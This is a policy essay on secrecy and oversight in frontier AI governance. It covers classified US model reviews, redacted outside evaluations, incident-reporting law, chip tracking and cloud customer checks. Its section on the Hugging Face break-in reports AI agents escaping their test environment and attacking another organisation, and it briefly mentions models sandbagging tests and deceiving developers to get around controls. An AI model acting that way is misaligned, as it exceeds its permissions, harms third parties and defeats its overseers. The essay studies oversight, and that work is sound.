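The American government's main scheme for examining frontier models has no equivalent board. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to design the scheme. They had to develop classified tests of a model's hacking ability, and the NSA's director would decide which models scored highly enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. Trump stated that this part of the order did not authorise any mandatory licence.

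The order classified the testing and required nondisclosure terms for the models that companies hand over. It did not call for secrecy about anything else. On 4 August officials showed a draft of the framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, but decided not to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

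Public knowledge of the government's framework comes from leaks. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had defined neither phrase. Several agencies would share the reviews, during which the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and limit its use even by the developer's own staff. Freely downloadable models were exempt, although Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials were considering adding them.

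Officials and their defenders said the framework was kept private for national security and because it was still changing. National security is a sound reason to keep the tests secret. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* pointed out that detailed hacking tests could help attackers improve their own tools. A developer who knew the questions could also train a model to do badly on them and escape review. Officials could publish who decides, what evidence they consider and how a company can appeal without creating either problem. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, made the same distinction, telling Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works.

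The second reason is weaker, because agencies routinely publish draft rules. It also didn't stop the largest companies from seeing this one. Campus Technology, citing Politico, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reviewed an earlier draft and sent joint comments, and that the White House accepted their request to let developers keep comparing versions of a model with users. Smaller developers and independent researchers had no similar chance.

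A Semafor columnist was more sympathetic, agreeing that nobody would trust secret tests for drugs or cars but arguing that there was little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. In this view, the scheme mainly gives the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep quiet. If so, there is a real reason for the secrecy, but the public shouldn't treat the review as a safety check.

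The five senators who asked about Anthropic's export controls suggested a workable format, an unclassified answer with a classified annex if needed. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework. He argued that the agencies carrying it out could not claim the president's privilege over a final decision. Such requests can force officials to justify each deletion, but they can take a long time.

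### Evidence that only one outsider has seen

Companies keep safety evidence secret too. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined internal Anthropic data to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Faster improvement affects public safety because it leaves less time to notice that a new model is dangerous.

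Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to say that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see how much they are taking on trust. They still can't check the reasoning, and METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

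Anthropic's reason for the redactions to METR's report was that the details could accelerate other AI developers. Withholding them serves the company's commercial interest, but there is also a safety argument for it, since rivals who copied the methods would speed up too. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, gave the same reason to a House of Commons committee that had asked for the full text. In White (2026), *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter of 4 December, she accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

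The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day. He accepted the case for not publishing the material and asked for it in confidence by 11 December instead (Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). His request is a fair test of Anthropic's concern about helping rivals, because a parliamentary committee doesn't train models. Anthropic could reasonably worry that members or their staff would leak the document, but it could address that worry by letting a few members read it in a supervised room. If it refused to let any officials read the document in confidence, the fear of helping rivals would not explain the refusal very well.

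An outside reviewer can keep a company's secrets and still disagree with it. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality and limits which staff know the most sensitive parts. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

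METR's weakness compared with the nuclear safety board is that it works by invitation, and the terms have varied between reviews. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape control. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had held back nothing further that was important to its conclusions. When METR examined how a laboratory speeds up its research, it had to leave out far more. A company that dislikes an assessment can also decline the next one, whereas the Energy Department can keep the safety board out only through an order, a law or vacant board seats.

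### Who disclosed the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reconstructed who knew what:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The attack reaches its peak |
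| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected its data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool inside OpenAI raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research organisations publish reports |

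OpenAI disclosed the incident within a day of finding the evidence, so this was not concealment like that at Savannah River. But the victim was the first to disclose it, as Martell was at Rocky Flats, because the problem had spread beyond the site. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, outsiders might never have heard of the incident.

OpenAI also chose the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, and set the terms of their review. The reviewers' staff spent six days at the company and concentrated on events from 7 to 13 July, although the agents' activity began in May. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, and METR called the access an excellent precedent. In their summary, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the reviewers stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions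 except where they noted it. OpenAI's own report omitted its instructions to the agents and included no code. Hugging Face, the victim, had less reason to be embarrassed, and its shorter account was the more useful technical record because it printed lines of code and evidence from its systems.

By early August Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had breached other organisations during testing. OpenAI's admission may have prompted other companies to look for similar breaches, and it made disclosing them less damaging.

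### What the law requires

The main American law on reporting AI incidents is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

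*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials decided the Hugging Face break-in didn't meet the reporting threshold. Under a similar test, the Tennessee uranium spill would not have been reportable either, since it injured nobody. If a foreign state stole the most capable model in the world, the theft would also not be reportable, at least until someone used the stolen copy to hurt people. A law meant to give early warning should require reports of such events whether or not anyone was hurt.

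California's SB 53 relies on companies to design their own precautions, while officials check what they claim (Ziosi, 2026, *Trust but Verify*). Ziosi argued that the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. After the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A few weeks later, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

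The state can still investigate afterwards. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported that he sued the company on 16 November, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the break-in. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, but Bonta knew to ask because the incident was already public.

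European rules are broader on this point. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and the accompanying code of practice sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights. In Britain, a House of Commons committee was still asking the government in its September letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) which reporting requirements applied and whether they were adequate.

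Whistleblowers can reveal some safety failures that secrecy would otherwise hide. SB 53 protects staff who warn the state attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer like Perkins would probably qualify, while a technician who saw an alarm might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking.

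Federal law also lets anyone reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. This helps employees whose companies mark everything confidential, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. Nuclear workers have had protection for raising safety concerns since 1978, and Congress extended it to weapons contractors in 1992. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would give AI workers a comparable federal right. Staff who handle classified work are more restricted, because the law protects them only if they take classified information to an inspector general, Congress or another authorised recipient.

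### Separating designs from accidents

Lawmakers could let designs and test questions stay secret but require companies and agencies to report incidents and publish procedures. This rule would have worked easily at Savannah River, Rocky Flats and Erwin, because officials can report how much plutonium escaped without stating how much a plant holds, and they can describe a spill without describing a submarine reactor. The public would also have got most of Penney's report. Disclosing the polonium release would have been harder, since naming polonium gave a clue to how British bombs worked. But Soviet spies had passed on the design of a polonium trigger in 1945, so the clue would have revealed little by 1957, and the people downwind needed the information.

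The flood study is harder. A dam that might fail is neither a design nor an incident, and publishing the details could in principle help an attacker as well as residents. Software flaws raise the same problem, because a laboratory that announces an unrepaired hole in its defences invites intruders. METR's missing evidence doesn't fit either, since it consists of research methods that also support a finding about safety. These cases need their own treatment:

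| Information | Who should see it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, training methods, test questions | Cleared reviewers | While they remain sensitive |
| Review rules and procedures | Everyone | Before officials apply them |
| Incidents | An official body, then the public | Within days, then after urgent repairs |
| Unrepaired weaknesses | An official body, then the public | At once, then by a fixed deadline |
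| Secret evidence for a safety finding | An outside reviewer and a few legislators | When the finding appears |

Under this version, the operator of the Oconee nuclear plant would have had a deadline to build higher flood defences, and the NRC would have published the study after that deadline. The White House could have kept its hacking tests secret and published the rest of the framework. Byrne's committee, or a similar body, could read METR's evidence without publishing it.

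Companies could get round the rule by describing an incident in terms of the secret methods involved and then withholding the whole account. SB 53 partly prevents this in the safety documents it requires companies to publish. A developer may remove trade secrets or security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Someone outside the company also needs the power to read that text and overrule the deletions. Otherwise the developer still decides what counts as secret, as NRC staff did with the flood study.

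A duty to report also does nothing about incidents the company hasn't noticed, and it may tempt a company not to look. OpenAI could not have reported the break-in on 13 July, because its monitoring had not alerted anyone. The law would have to require monitoring as well as reports, and penalise a late discovery caused by poor monitoring more heavily than a prompt admission. Largely the same logs would reveal a runaway agent and a thief copying the weights, so a laboratory that already keeps good security logs would have little extra to build.

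## Tracking chips and cloud customers

A thief who copies a model without appearing in any log still needs chips to run it. Chips are the nearest thing AI has to a countable material, since they are physical objects that can't be copied as a model can. They cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand exceeds supply. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. If those few firms keep good records, a government can know where almost every advanced chip started out.

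Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because they can be counted individually and have serial numbers, so there is no measurement error to conceal a theft. But plutonium had few lawful buyers, while banks, universities and film studios all buy AI chips, so anyone tracking chips has to find a few worrying uses among many legitimate ones.

### Registers of large holdings

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for governments to check compliance with an agreed limit on training runs. Authorities would first track chips through the supply chain, so that no one could build up a large hidden stock. Software on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, and the developer would keep enough records to prove which training run had produced it. An inspector could then check the snapshot against the records.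 Shavit wanted the developer's model and data to stay confidential, so the snapshot would have to be a kind of fingerprint, since a readable copy would give thieves another place to steal the weights.

Inspectors could check a random sample of registered chips instead of every one. If a forbidden run used 1 percent of all registered chips, a sample of 460 would include at least one chip from the run 99 times out of 100. Sampling would not detect a run that used only unregistered chips.

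The United States came closest to a register with President Biden's executive order of October 2023. It required companies to tell the Commerce Department about any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 50,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, depending on how precisely the chips calculate. Very few companies own that many, so the requirement affected almost no one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had finished its rule on regular reporting.

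### How chips leave the books

A register of large chip holdings would miss most smugglers, who buy through small firms. The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method alleged in cases filed between November 2025 and October 2026. A front company, in one case a Florida business called Janford Realtor, bought the hardware legally from an American supplier. The paperwork named a buyer who never took delivery, and a broker in Southeast Asia sent the goods on to China. Prosecutors have charged eleven people, and two have pleaded guilty.

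In a separate case, the largest, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro in March 2026 over at least $2.5 billion worth of equipment. They allege that the group used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector (Choudhury, 2026, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*). Fake equipment can fool an inspector who only counts boxes, so a register also needs some way to test that each chip is genuine.

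The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The top of that range is more than ten times the bottom, whereas the plutonium regulators argued over a margin of half a percent. Such a wide range suggests that nobody is keeping a proper count of the chips.

### Location checks

A location check tests where a chip is now, whereas a register records where it went when someone bought it. A computer at a known address sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware, and the computer times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes two milliseconds for the round trip came from at most 200 kilometres away. Smugglers can delay a reply but can't make it arrive early, so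 a chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, can't appear to be in Singapore unless someone extracts its key.

Eight members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require such checks (Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025)). As drafted, it would also accept site inspections or a company's own attestations. The chip industry's trade association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia's representatives had privately told Bill Foster, a physicist and one of the bill's sponsors, that chip tracking was feasible.

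Nvidia has since largely settled that argument itself. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds (cloud firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence tool to verify chips' identity and location for government audits. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips and combines data from the servers with the delay in their communications (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026)). Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, and CSET puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles at best (Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026)), which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres.

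On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Unlike most security-state measures, the act would have both a time limit and a role for legislators.

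Checking a server's location gives officials information with almost no loss of public liberty. Reuters reported that Foster's original plan included stopping unlicensed chips from starting up. He now intends to propose a licence to operate advanced chips, which the system would verify before a chip could connect. Such a licence would restrict liberty more than a location check because it would let officials switch off a data centre. A government might want that power for reasons unrelated to smuggling, and a hacker who stole the signing keys would have it too.

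Fortune (2025) reported that Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in 2025 over claims that the company could track and remotely disable its chips. Beijing had its own reasons to discourage purchases from Nvidia, but friendly governments could also reasonably object to hospital computers that can be disabled from abroad.

### Reports of large training runs

Counting and locating chips doesn't reveal what their owners do with them. To find that out, lawmakers have mostly used compute thresholds, under which a developer must report a model once its training passes a set number of operations.

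An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. In training it might achieve 40 percent of that, or about 3.5×10^19 operations per day. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, would therefore take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips working for 100 days. At an illustrative rent of $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $140 million. Few customers could afford that, and those that could would have legal staff.

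California's SB 53 uses the same figure to define a frontier model. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, which would take about 2,900 chips running for 100 days. A developer whose model reaches it must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk unless the developer shows otherwise. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

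It will probably need to, because better training methods keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. The table uses Aschenbrenner's estimate of a threefold gain each year and assumes the chips themselves do not improve.

| Years from now | Operations for the same result | Chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3×10^25 | 9,600 |
| 2 | 1.1×10^25 | 3,200 |
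| 3 | 3.7×10^24 | 1,100 |
| 4 | 1.2×10^24 | 360 |

To keep catching models with a particular dangerous ability, regulators would have to cut the reporting threshold by two-thirds every year, and after four years they would be collecting reports from anyone who rents 360 chips for a season. If they only wanted to watch the leading developers, they would have to raise the threshold as those developers spend more. Both aims are reasonable, but they require different thresholds. Watching only the leading developers keeps the system small, and it gives up little if models with last year's abilities are already free to download.

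Compute is also an imperfect sign of danger. Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between training compute and risk is uncertain and changing. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill that year, he similarly wrote that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". Defenders of thresholds mostly reply that a threshold only determines whom to examine, and that examiners then judge the risk. I think that is right, but a threshold still misses dangerous models that never reach it.

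Models also do more of their computation after training than they used to. A model that reasons about a problem for hours can outperform one that had far more training but answers immediately, and a threshold on training compute does not cover those hours of reasoning. A distilled model may also stay under the threshold because it needs little training compute of its own.

The threshold is weakest against someone who has stolen the weights, because the thief doesn't need to train the model. Suppose the stolen model needs two trillion operations to write one token, and the thief runs 10,000 AI agents that each write a million tokens a day. They would use 2×10^22 operations daily, which about 580 chips could supply at the rate above. Real systems run less efficiently, so the thief might need ten times as many chips. The useful work in 100 days would still total only 2×10^24 operations, a fiftieth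 of the threshold in Biden's order. A government can use reports of training runs to track rival developers, but it would rarely detect a thief that way.

### Identity checks on cloud customers

Someone who needs a few thousand chips can rent them by the hour from cloud companies instead of smuggling them, and the data centres that house them would pass any location check. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed adapting banks' know-your-customer (KYC) rules to cloud companies. The companies would verify customers who rent more than a threshold amount of compute, keep records on them and report high-risk ones to the government. The threshold would change over time so that the scheme covered only frontier developers.

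*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) examines whether cloud companies could do this. Besides checking identities, a company can do compute accounting, which means multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the hours they run. It already has most of these figures because it bills for them. It can also try to classify the job by its data traffic, since chips that are training a model exchange data with each other almost constantly, while chips that serve a chatbot mostly exchange small amounts with users. A customer can hide a big job by splitting it between several cloud companies, which would then have to compare records to find it.

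The first American proposal, which the Commerce Department made in January 2024, covered far more people. It would have required cloud companies to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, whatever the size of the account, and collect details such as payment sources and internet addresses. Companies would also have had to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with hacking. A company can't tell which customers are foreign without checking everyone, so even someone renting a small server for a website would have had to prove their nationality. Commerce did not finish the rule before Biden left office. Trump then revoked the order behind the training reports, but the customer checks rested on an order he had signed himself in 2021.

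Commerce's November 2026 rule on remote access is narrower. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips that they know will go into a data centre giving "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. A subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is based there. The limit is 12 million points of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. That is roughly 750 H100s, at about 16,000 points each.

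In 100 days, 750 chips could train a model with about 2.6×10^24 operations, a quarter of the EU's threshold, so the rule is a real obstacle to training a frontier model. It is a much weaker obstacle to using one, because in the example above the same 750 chips would run 13,000 agents on a stolen model, or 1,300 at a tenth of the efficiency. Data centres that share resources over a network count as one, but a Chinese company could apparently rent just under the limit in each of several unconnected ones.

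The rule also depends on someone knowing who the customers are. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Nvidia now asks neoclouds for lists of their customers, and how much capacity each one needs, before allocating them any chips. This may well help Nvidia comply, but it also tells the dominant chip maker a great deal about its customers' businesses. Nvidia has not published the requirement, whereas a government would normally have to publish a rule and invite comments before collecting the same lists.

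Checks abroad also miss buyers in the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation, which found that Chinese-owned firms based in the United States have bought advanced chips and then leased or sold some of them to companies in Southeast Asia. The first sale needs no export licence because it takes place inside the country.

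### What happened to bank reporting

Banks have done this kind of work since Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970. They must report cash transactions above $10,000. The Treasury set that threshold in the early 1970s, when it was worth more than $70,000 in today's money. Every year since, inflation has extended the requirement to smaller transactions in real terms, without a vote. The Treasury's financial crimes office received about 20.8 million of these reports in fiscal 2023.

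Banks must also report transactions that look suspicious. They and other firms filed about 62,000 such reports in 1996, the first year of the present system, and 4.6 million in fiscal 2023. Part of the increase came from regulators extending the requirement to other businesses, such as casinos and money transmitters. But banks also have a strong incentive to file when in doubt, because regulators can fine them heavily for missing a criminal and don't penalize them for reporting an innocent customer.

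In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of them about the results of their monitoring for suspicious activity. In one year they reviewed about 16 million automated alerts and filed some 640,000 suspicious-activity reports. At the median bank, about 4 percent of the reports led to any follow-up by law enforcement. If that figure held across the group, about one alert in 600 led to follow-up. Banks want lighter reporting duties, and the survey understates how much the reports are used because investigators also search old ones later. Tax investigators have found that more than four in five of the cases they recommend for prosecution involve someone named in a filing. But there are some 25 million filings a year, so they also name many innocent people.

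Banks also drop customers who cost more to check than they bring in. Firms that send migrants' money to Somalia lost their American accounts this way, and a 2017 study for the Charity & Security Network found that two-thirds of American charities working abroad had trouble with banks. The law forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them, so a customer who loses an account may never learn why.

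A threshold of 29,000 chips would produce few enough reports for officials to read them all. The record of bank reporting warns against keeping a threshold fixed as its significance changes, or adding small customers because the system already exists. A cloud company that faced fines for missing a spy would probably also turn away Chinese students and small foreign start-ups before profitable customers.

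### If destruction became cheap

Nick Bostrom made the most general argument for watching everyone in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. In one of his examples, anyone can make a nuclear explosion from household materials. Even if almost nobody wanted to, a few people in a world of billions would. Bostrom thought that stopping them might take extremely effective preventive policing, and he imagined everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones that computers monitor for signs of bomb-making. He didn't claim that a black-ball technology exists, and he recognised that the surveillance could itself support a tyranny.

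Bostrom's argument depends on the ingredients being easy to get. Real nuclear weapons need fissile material, so governments can guard that material without monitoring households. Training a frontier model similarly needs tens of thousands of chips, and as long as that holds, governments can track chips instead of people. Bostrom's case gets stronger if a dangerous model comes to need only 360 chips, and later a single desktop computer. By then, a threshold low enough to cover dangerous models would also cover ordinary households. A government would have to choose between near-total surveillance and defences that work even after the technology has spread, such as repaired software and better protection against disease.

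Many open-source developers would rather build those defences from the start, because once they have published a model's weights, no seller can check who uses it. They also fear that reporting duties would suit large companies with compliance departments and drive out volunteers and universities. A high reporting threshold addresses that fear for now. It doesn't solve the problem of published weights, because checks at the cloud company can still limit how many chips a person rents but not what they run at home.

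Civil-liberties groups have fought this kind of record-keeping before. In 1974 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the Bank Secrecy Act that the American Civil Liberties Union had joined, finding the group's own claim premature. Two years later the Court held that people have no constitutional privacy interest in records their bank keeps about them. Judges have since narrowed that principle for mobile phone location data, but a government could still argue that it covers a cloud company's customer records.

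Supporters of cloud checks reply, largely correctly, that a cloud company can report the size of a job without looking at its content. The number of chips, the hours used and a verified customer name are enough to show that someone has trained a very large model, without revealing its data or what it says. But an official can't tell from these figures whether the model is for designing medicines or for hacking, and will want to ask. The size of a job is also a commercial secret, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent out much of the world's compute, develop models that compete with their customers'.

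Congress could address the follow-up questions by requiring a court order before anyone inspects a customer's code or data. It could also set a legal threshold, perhaps 1,000 chips for 100 days, below which no agency may demand reports. By the estimates in the table, models with today's frontier abilities would fall below that threshold in a little over three years, and extending the checks to smaller customers would then require a public vote.

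## Surveillance of outsiders and emergency powers after a theft

Identity checks on cloud customers would affect people who choose to rent chips. The most serious predictions of the 1970s concerned people with no connection to the nuclear industry, whom the state might watch before a theft and search after one.

### What Ayres and Barton expected

A report to the AEC had called infiltration the most important way of learning about groups that might steal plutonium. Ayres noted that the Supreme Court put almost no limits on informers. Wiretaps needed a warrant, but judges refused none of the 816 applications made in 1971 and only five of 860 in 1972. Ayres also expected officials to tap phones without warrants by claiming a foreign threat. One court had already accepted that claim about the Jewish Defense League, an American group, because Moscow had threatened to retaliate against Americans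 for the group's activities.

After a theft, police would have to enter buildings, because well-sealed plutonium is hard to detect from a distance. In 1967 the Supreme Court allowed building inspectors to use warrants covering whole areas, and Ayres thought the same reasoning would let police search a neighbourhood for a bomb. The government might also impose curfews, evacuations and military trials. Ayres expected judges to review martial law only afterwards, when they could do little more than free prisoners or award damages.

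John Barton, a Stanford law professor, studied the same questions for the NRC in 1975. According to Diamond's *Nuclear Power and the Security Imperative* (1981), Barton foresaw tanks in the streets, troops searching houses without warrants, and the detention of dissidents. Six years later, in *The Civil Liberties Implications of a Nuclear Emergency*, he still thought courts would probably uphold an area search. He considered detention riskier, because police who don't need evidence for a trial have less reason to respect a suspect's rights. But he ranked a crisis among the less serious threats to liberty and considered routine surveillance in a plutonium economy the worst.

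Barton's main evidence was the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, after which the public blamed the government and showed no wish to give officials more power. He admitted that people would probably react differently to foreign attackers, as they had to Soviet nuclear spying. The most likely thief of a frontier model is a foreign state, so his reassurance applies poorly to AI.

The two also disagreed about legislating in advance. Ayres wanted Congress to settle the rules for wiretaps before recycling began. Barton had once considered a law defining emergency powers, but by 1981 he opposed the idea because such laws encourage governments to use the powers and can weaken the ordinary rules. This is a good objection to writing AI emergency powers into law early, especially powers with no clear use.

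### Watching opponents of nuclear power

Dissenters were put under surveillance even though plutonium recycling never went ahead. In *Response*, a 1981 conference talk, Peterzell counted the incidents that the Center for National Security Studies, a civil liberties group, had documented since 1973. Police or utility companies had photographed protesters or noted their licence plates in 31 cases, infiltrated groups in 14 and tried to disrupt them in 18.

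In California, a police infiltrator urged an anti-nuclear group to turn violent and tried to bring a weapon to a demonstration. After the group was arrested for trespassing, he gave its lawyers false information. In Pennsylvania, an investigation of a group found no crime, but three-quarters of its members left.

Private organisations were responsible for more than 40 percent of the incidents. Georgia Power had nine investigators and an annual budget of $750,000 for intelligence. In 1975 a Virginia utility asked the state legislature for broad arrest powers and access to confidential records, and received arrest powers on its own property. People spied on by a company have few legal remedies, since most constitutional rights apply only against the government. The same would be true if an AI company hired detectives to watch its critics.

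Peterzell found no coordinated national campaign, and left open whether nuclear power required this surveillance or police simply watch protest movements. The second explanation looks stronger, because there was little separated plutonium in commercial use to steal. Fear of sabotage at reactors might justify some of the surveillance, but it hardly explains infiltrators who encouraged violence.

The regulator's own role in surveillance is less clear. In August 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) told the American Civil Liberties Union that it had no documents on people or groups who opposed government or utility energy policies. But the civil liberties lawyer Frank Donner, speaking at the same conference as Peterzell, said the commission had paid a private firm for a report called "Establishing a Tactical Intelligence Function". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Threat Assessment*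 explains that the agency follows intelligence about possible attackers, which is a proper job for a regulator, but there is a danger that someone will start counting protesters as attackers.

In Britain, Flowers reported that an effective plutonium security force would have to infiltrate organisations, monitor members of the public and have powers to clear whole areas. The atomic energy authority's armed police grew from 400 to 600 between 1976 and 1979, and their chief answered to no elected assembly. In 1985 the New Statesman (1985) reported that detectives investigating the murder of Hilda Murrell, an anti-nuclear campaigner, had questioned private investigators about surveillance of nuclear power protesters. (A court convicted a local man of the murder in 2005.)

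The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament opposed nuclear weapons, so its case is only a parallel for AI. Its lawyers told a public inquiry that MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, had watched it because of its influence on public opinion and elections, according to the Public Interest Law Centre's *#Spycops* (2024). If so, the surveillance did more to protect the government of the day than to protect secrets.

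### Watching opponents of AI

Police have begun to watch some of AI's opponents too. *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) describes a law enforcement document showing that police scan social media for posts against AI data centres. Most of these posts object to a building and come from people who have no access to an AI model and no obvious use for one.

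A dispute over police cameras has followed a similar course. *Cops Warned to Look for 'Suspicious Behavior' From People Opposing Flock* (Koebler, 2026) reported in October that a document told police to expect "emotional confrontations" at council meetings about Flock, a company that sells licence-plate readers. In 1978, Los Angeles council members ejected police who were filming a hearing on a proposed nuclear plant, not knowing that one of the audience's leaders was an undercover officer.

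The systems for wider monitoring already exist. Patel (2026) argues in *Co-opting Local Police to Suppress Dissent* that a presidential order known as NSPM-7 has turned post-September 11 cooperation between federal and local police against the administration's political opponents. Sledge (2026) reports in *How Local Cops Are Running With Trump's NSPM-7 Attacks on Antifa* that local police acting under the order accused a legal assistance group of belonging to a vast antifa conspiracy. Senator Joseph McCarthy had targeted the same group in the 1950s.

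Police have reason to investigate particular threats. Wired reported in November 2025 that OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from a man previously associated with the protest group Stop AI. Police would need evidence about him to investigate, but they would not need files on everyone who dislikes data centres.

### Why a search would not bring the weights back

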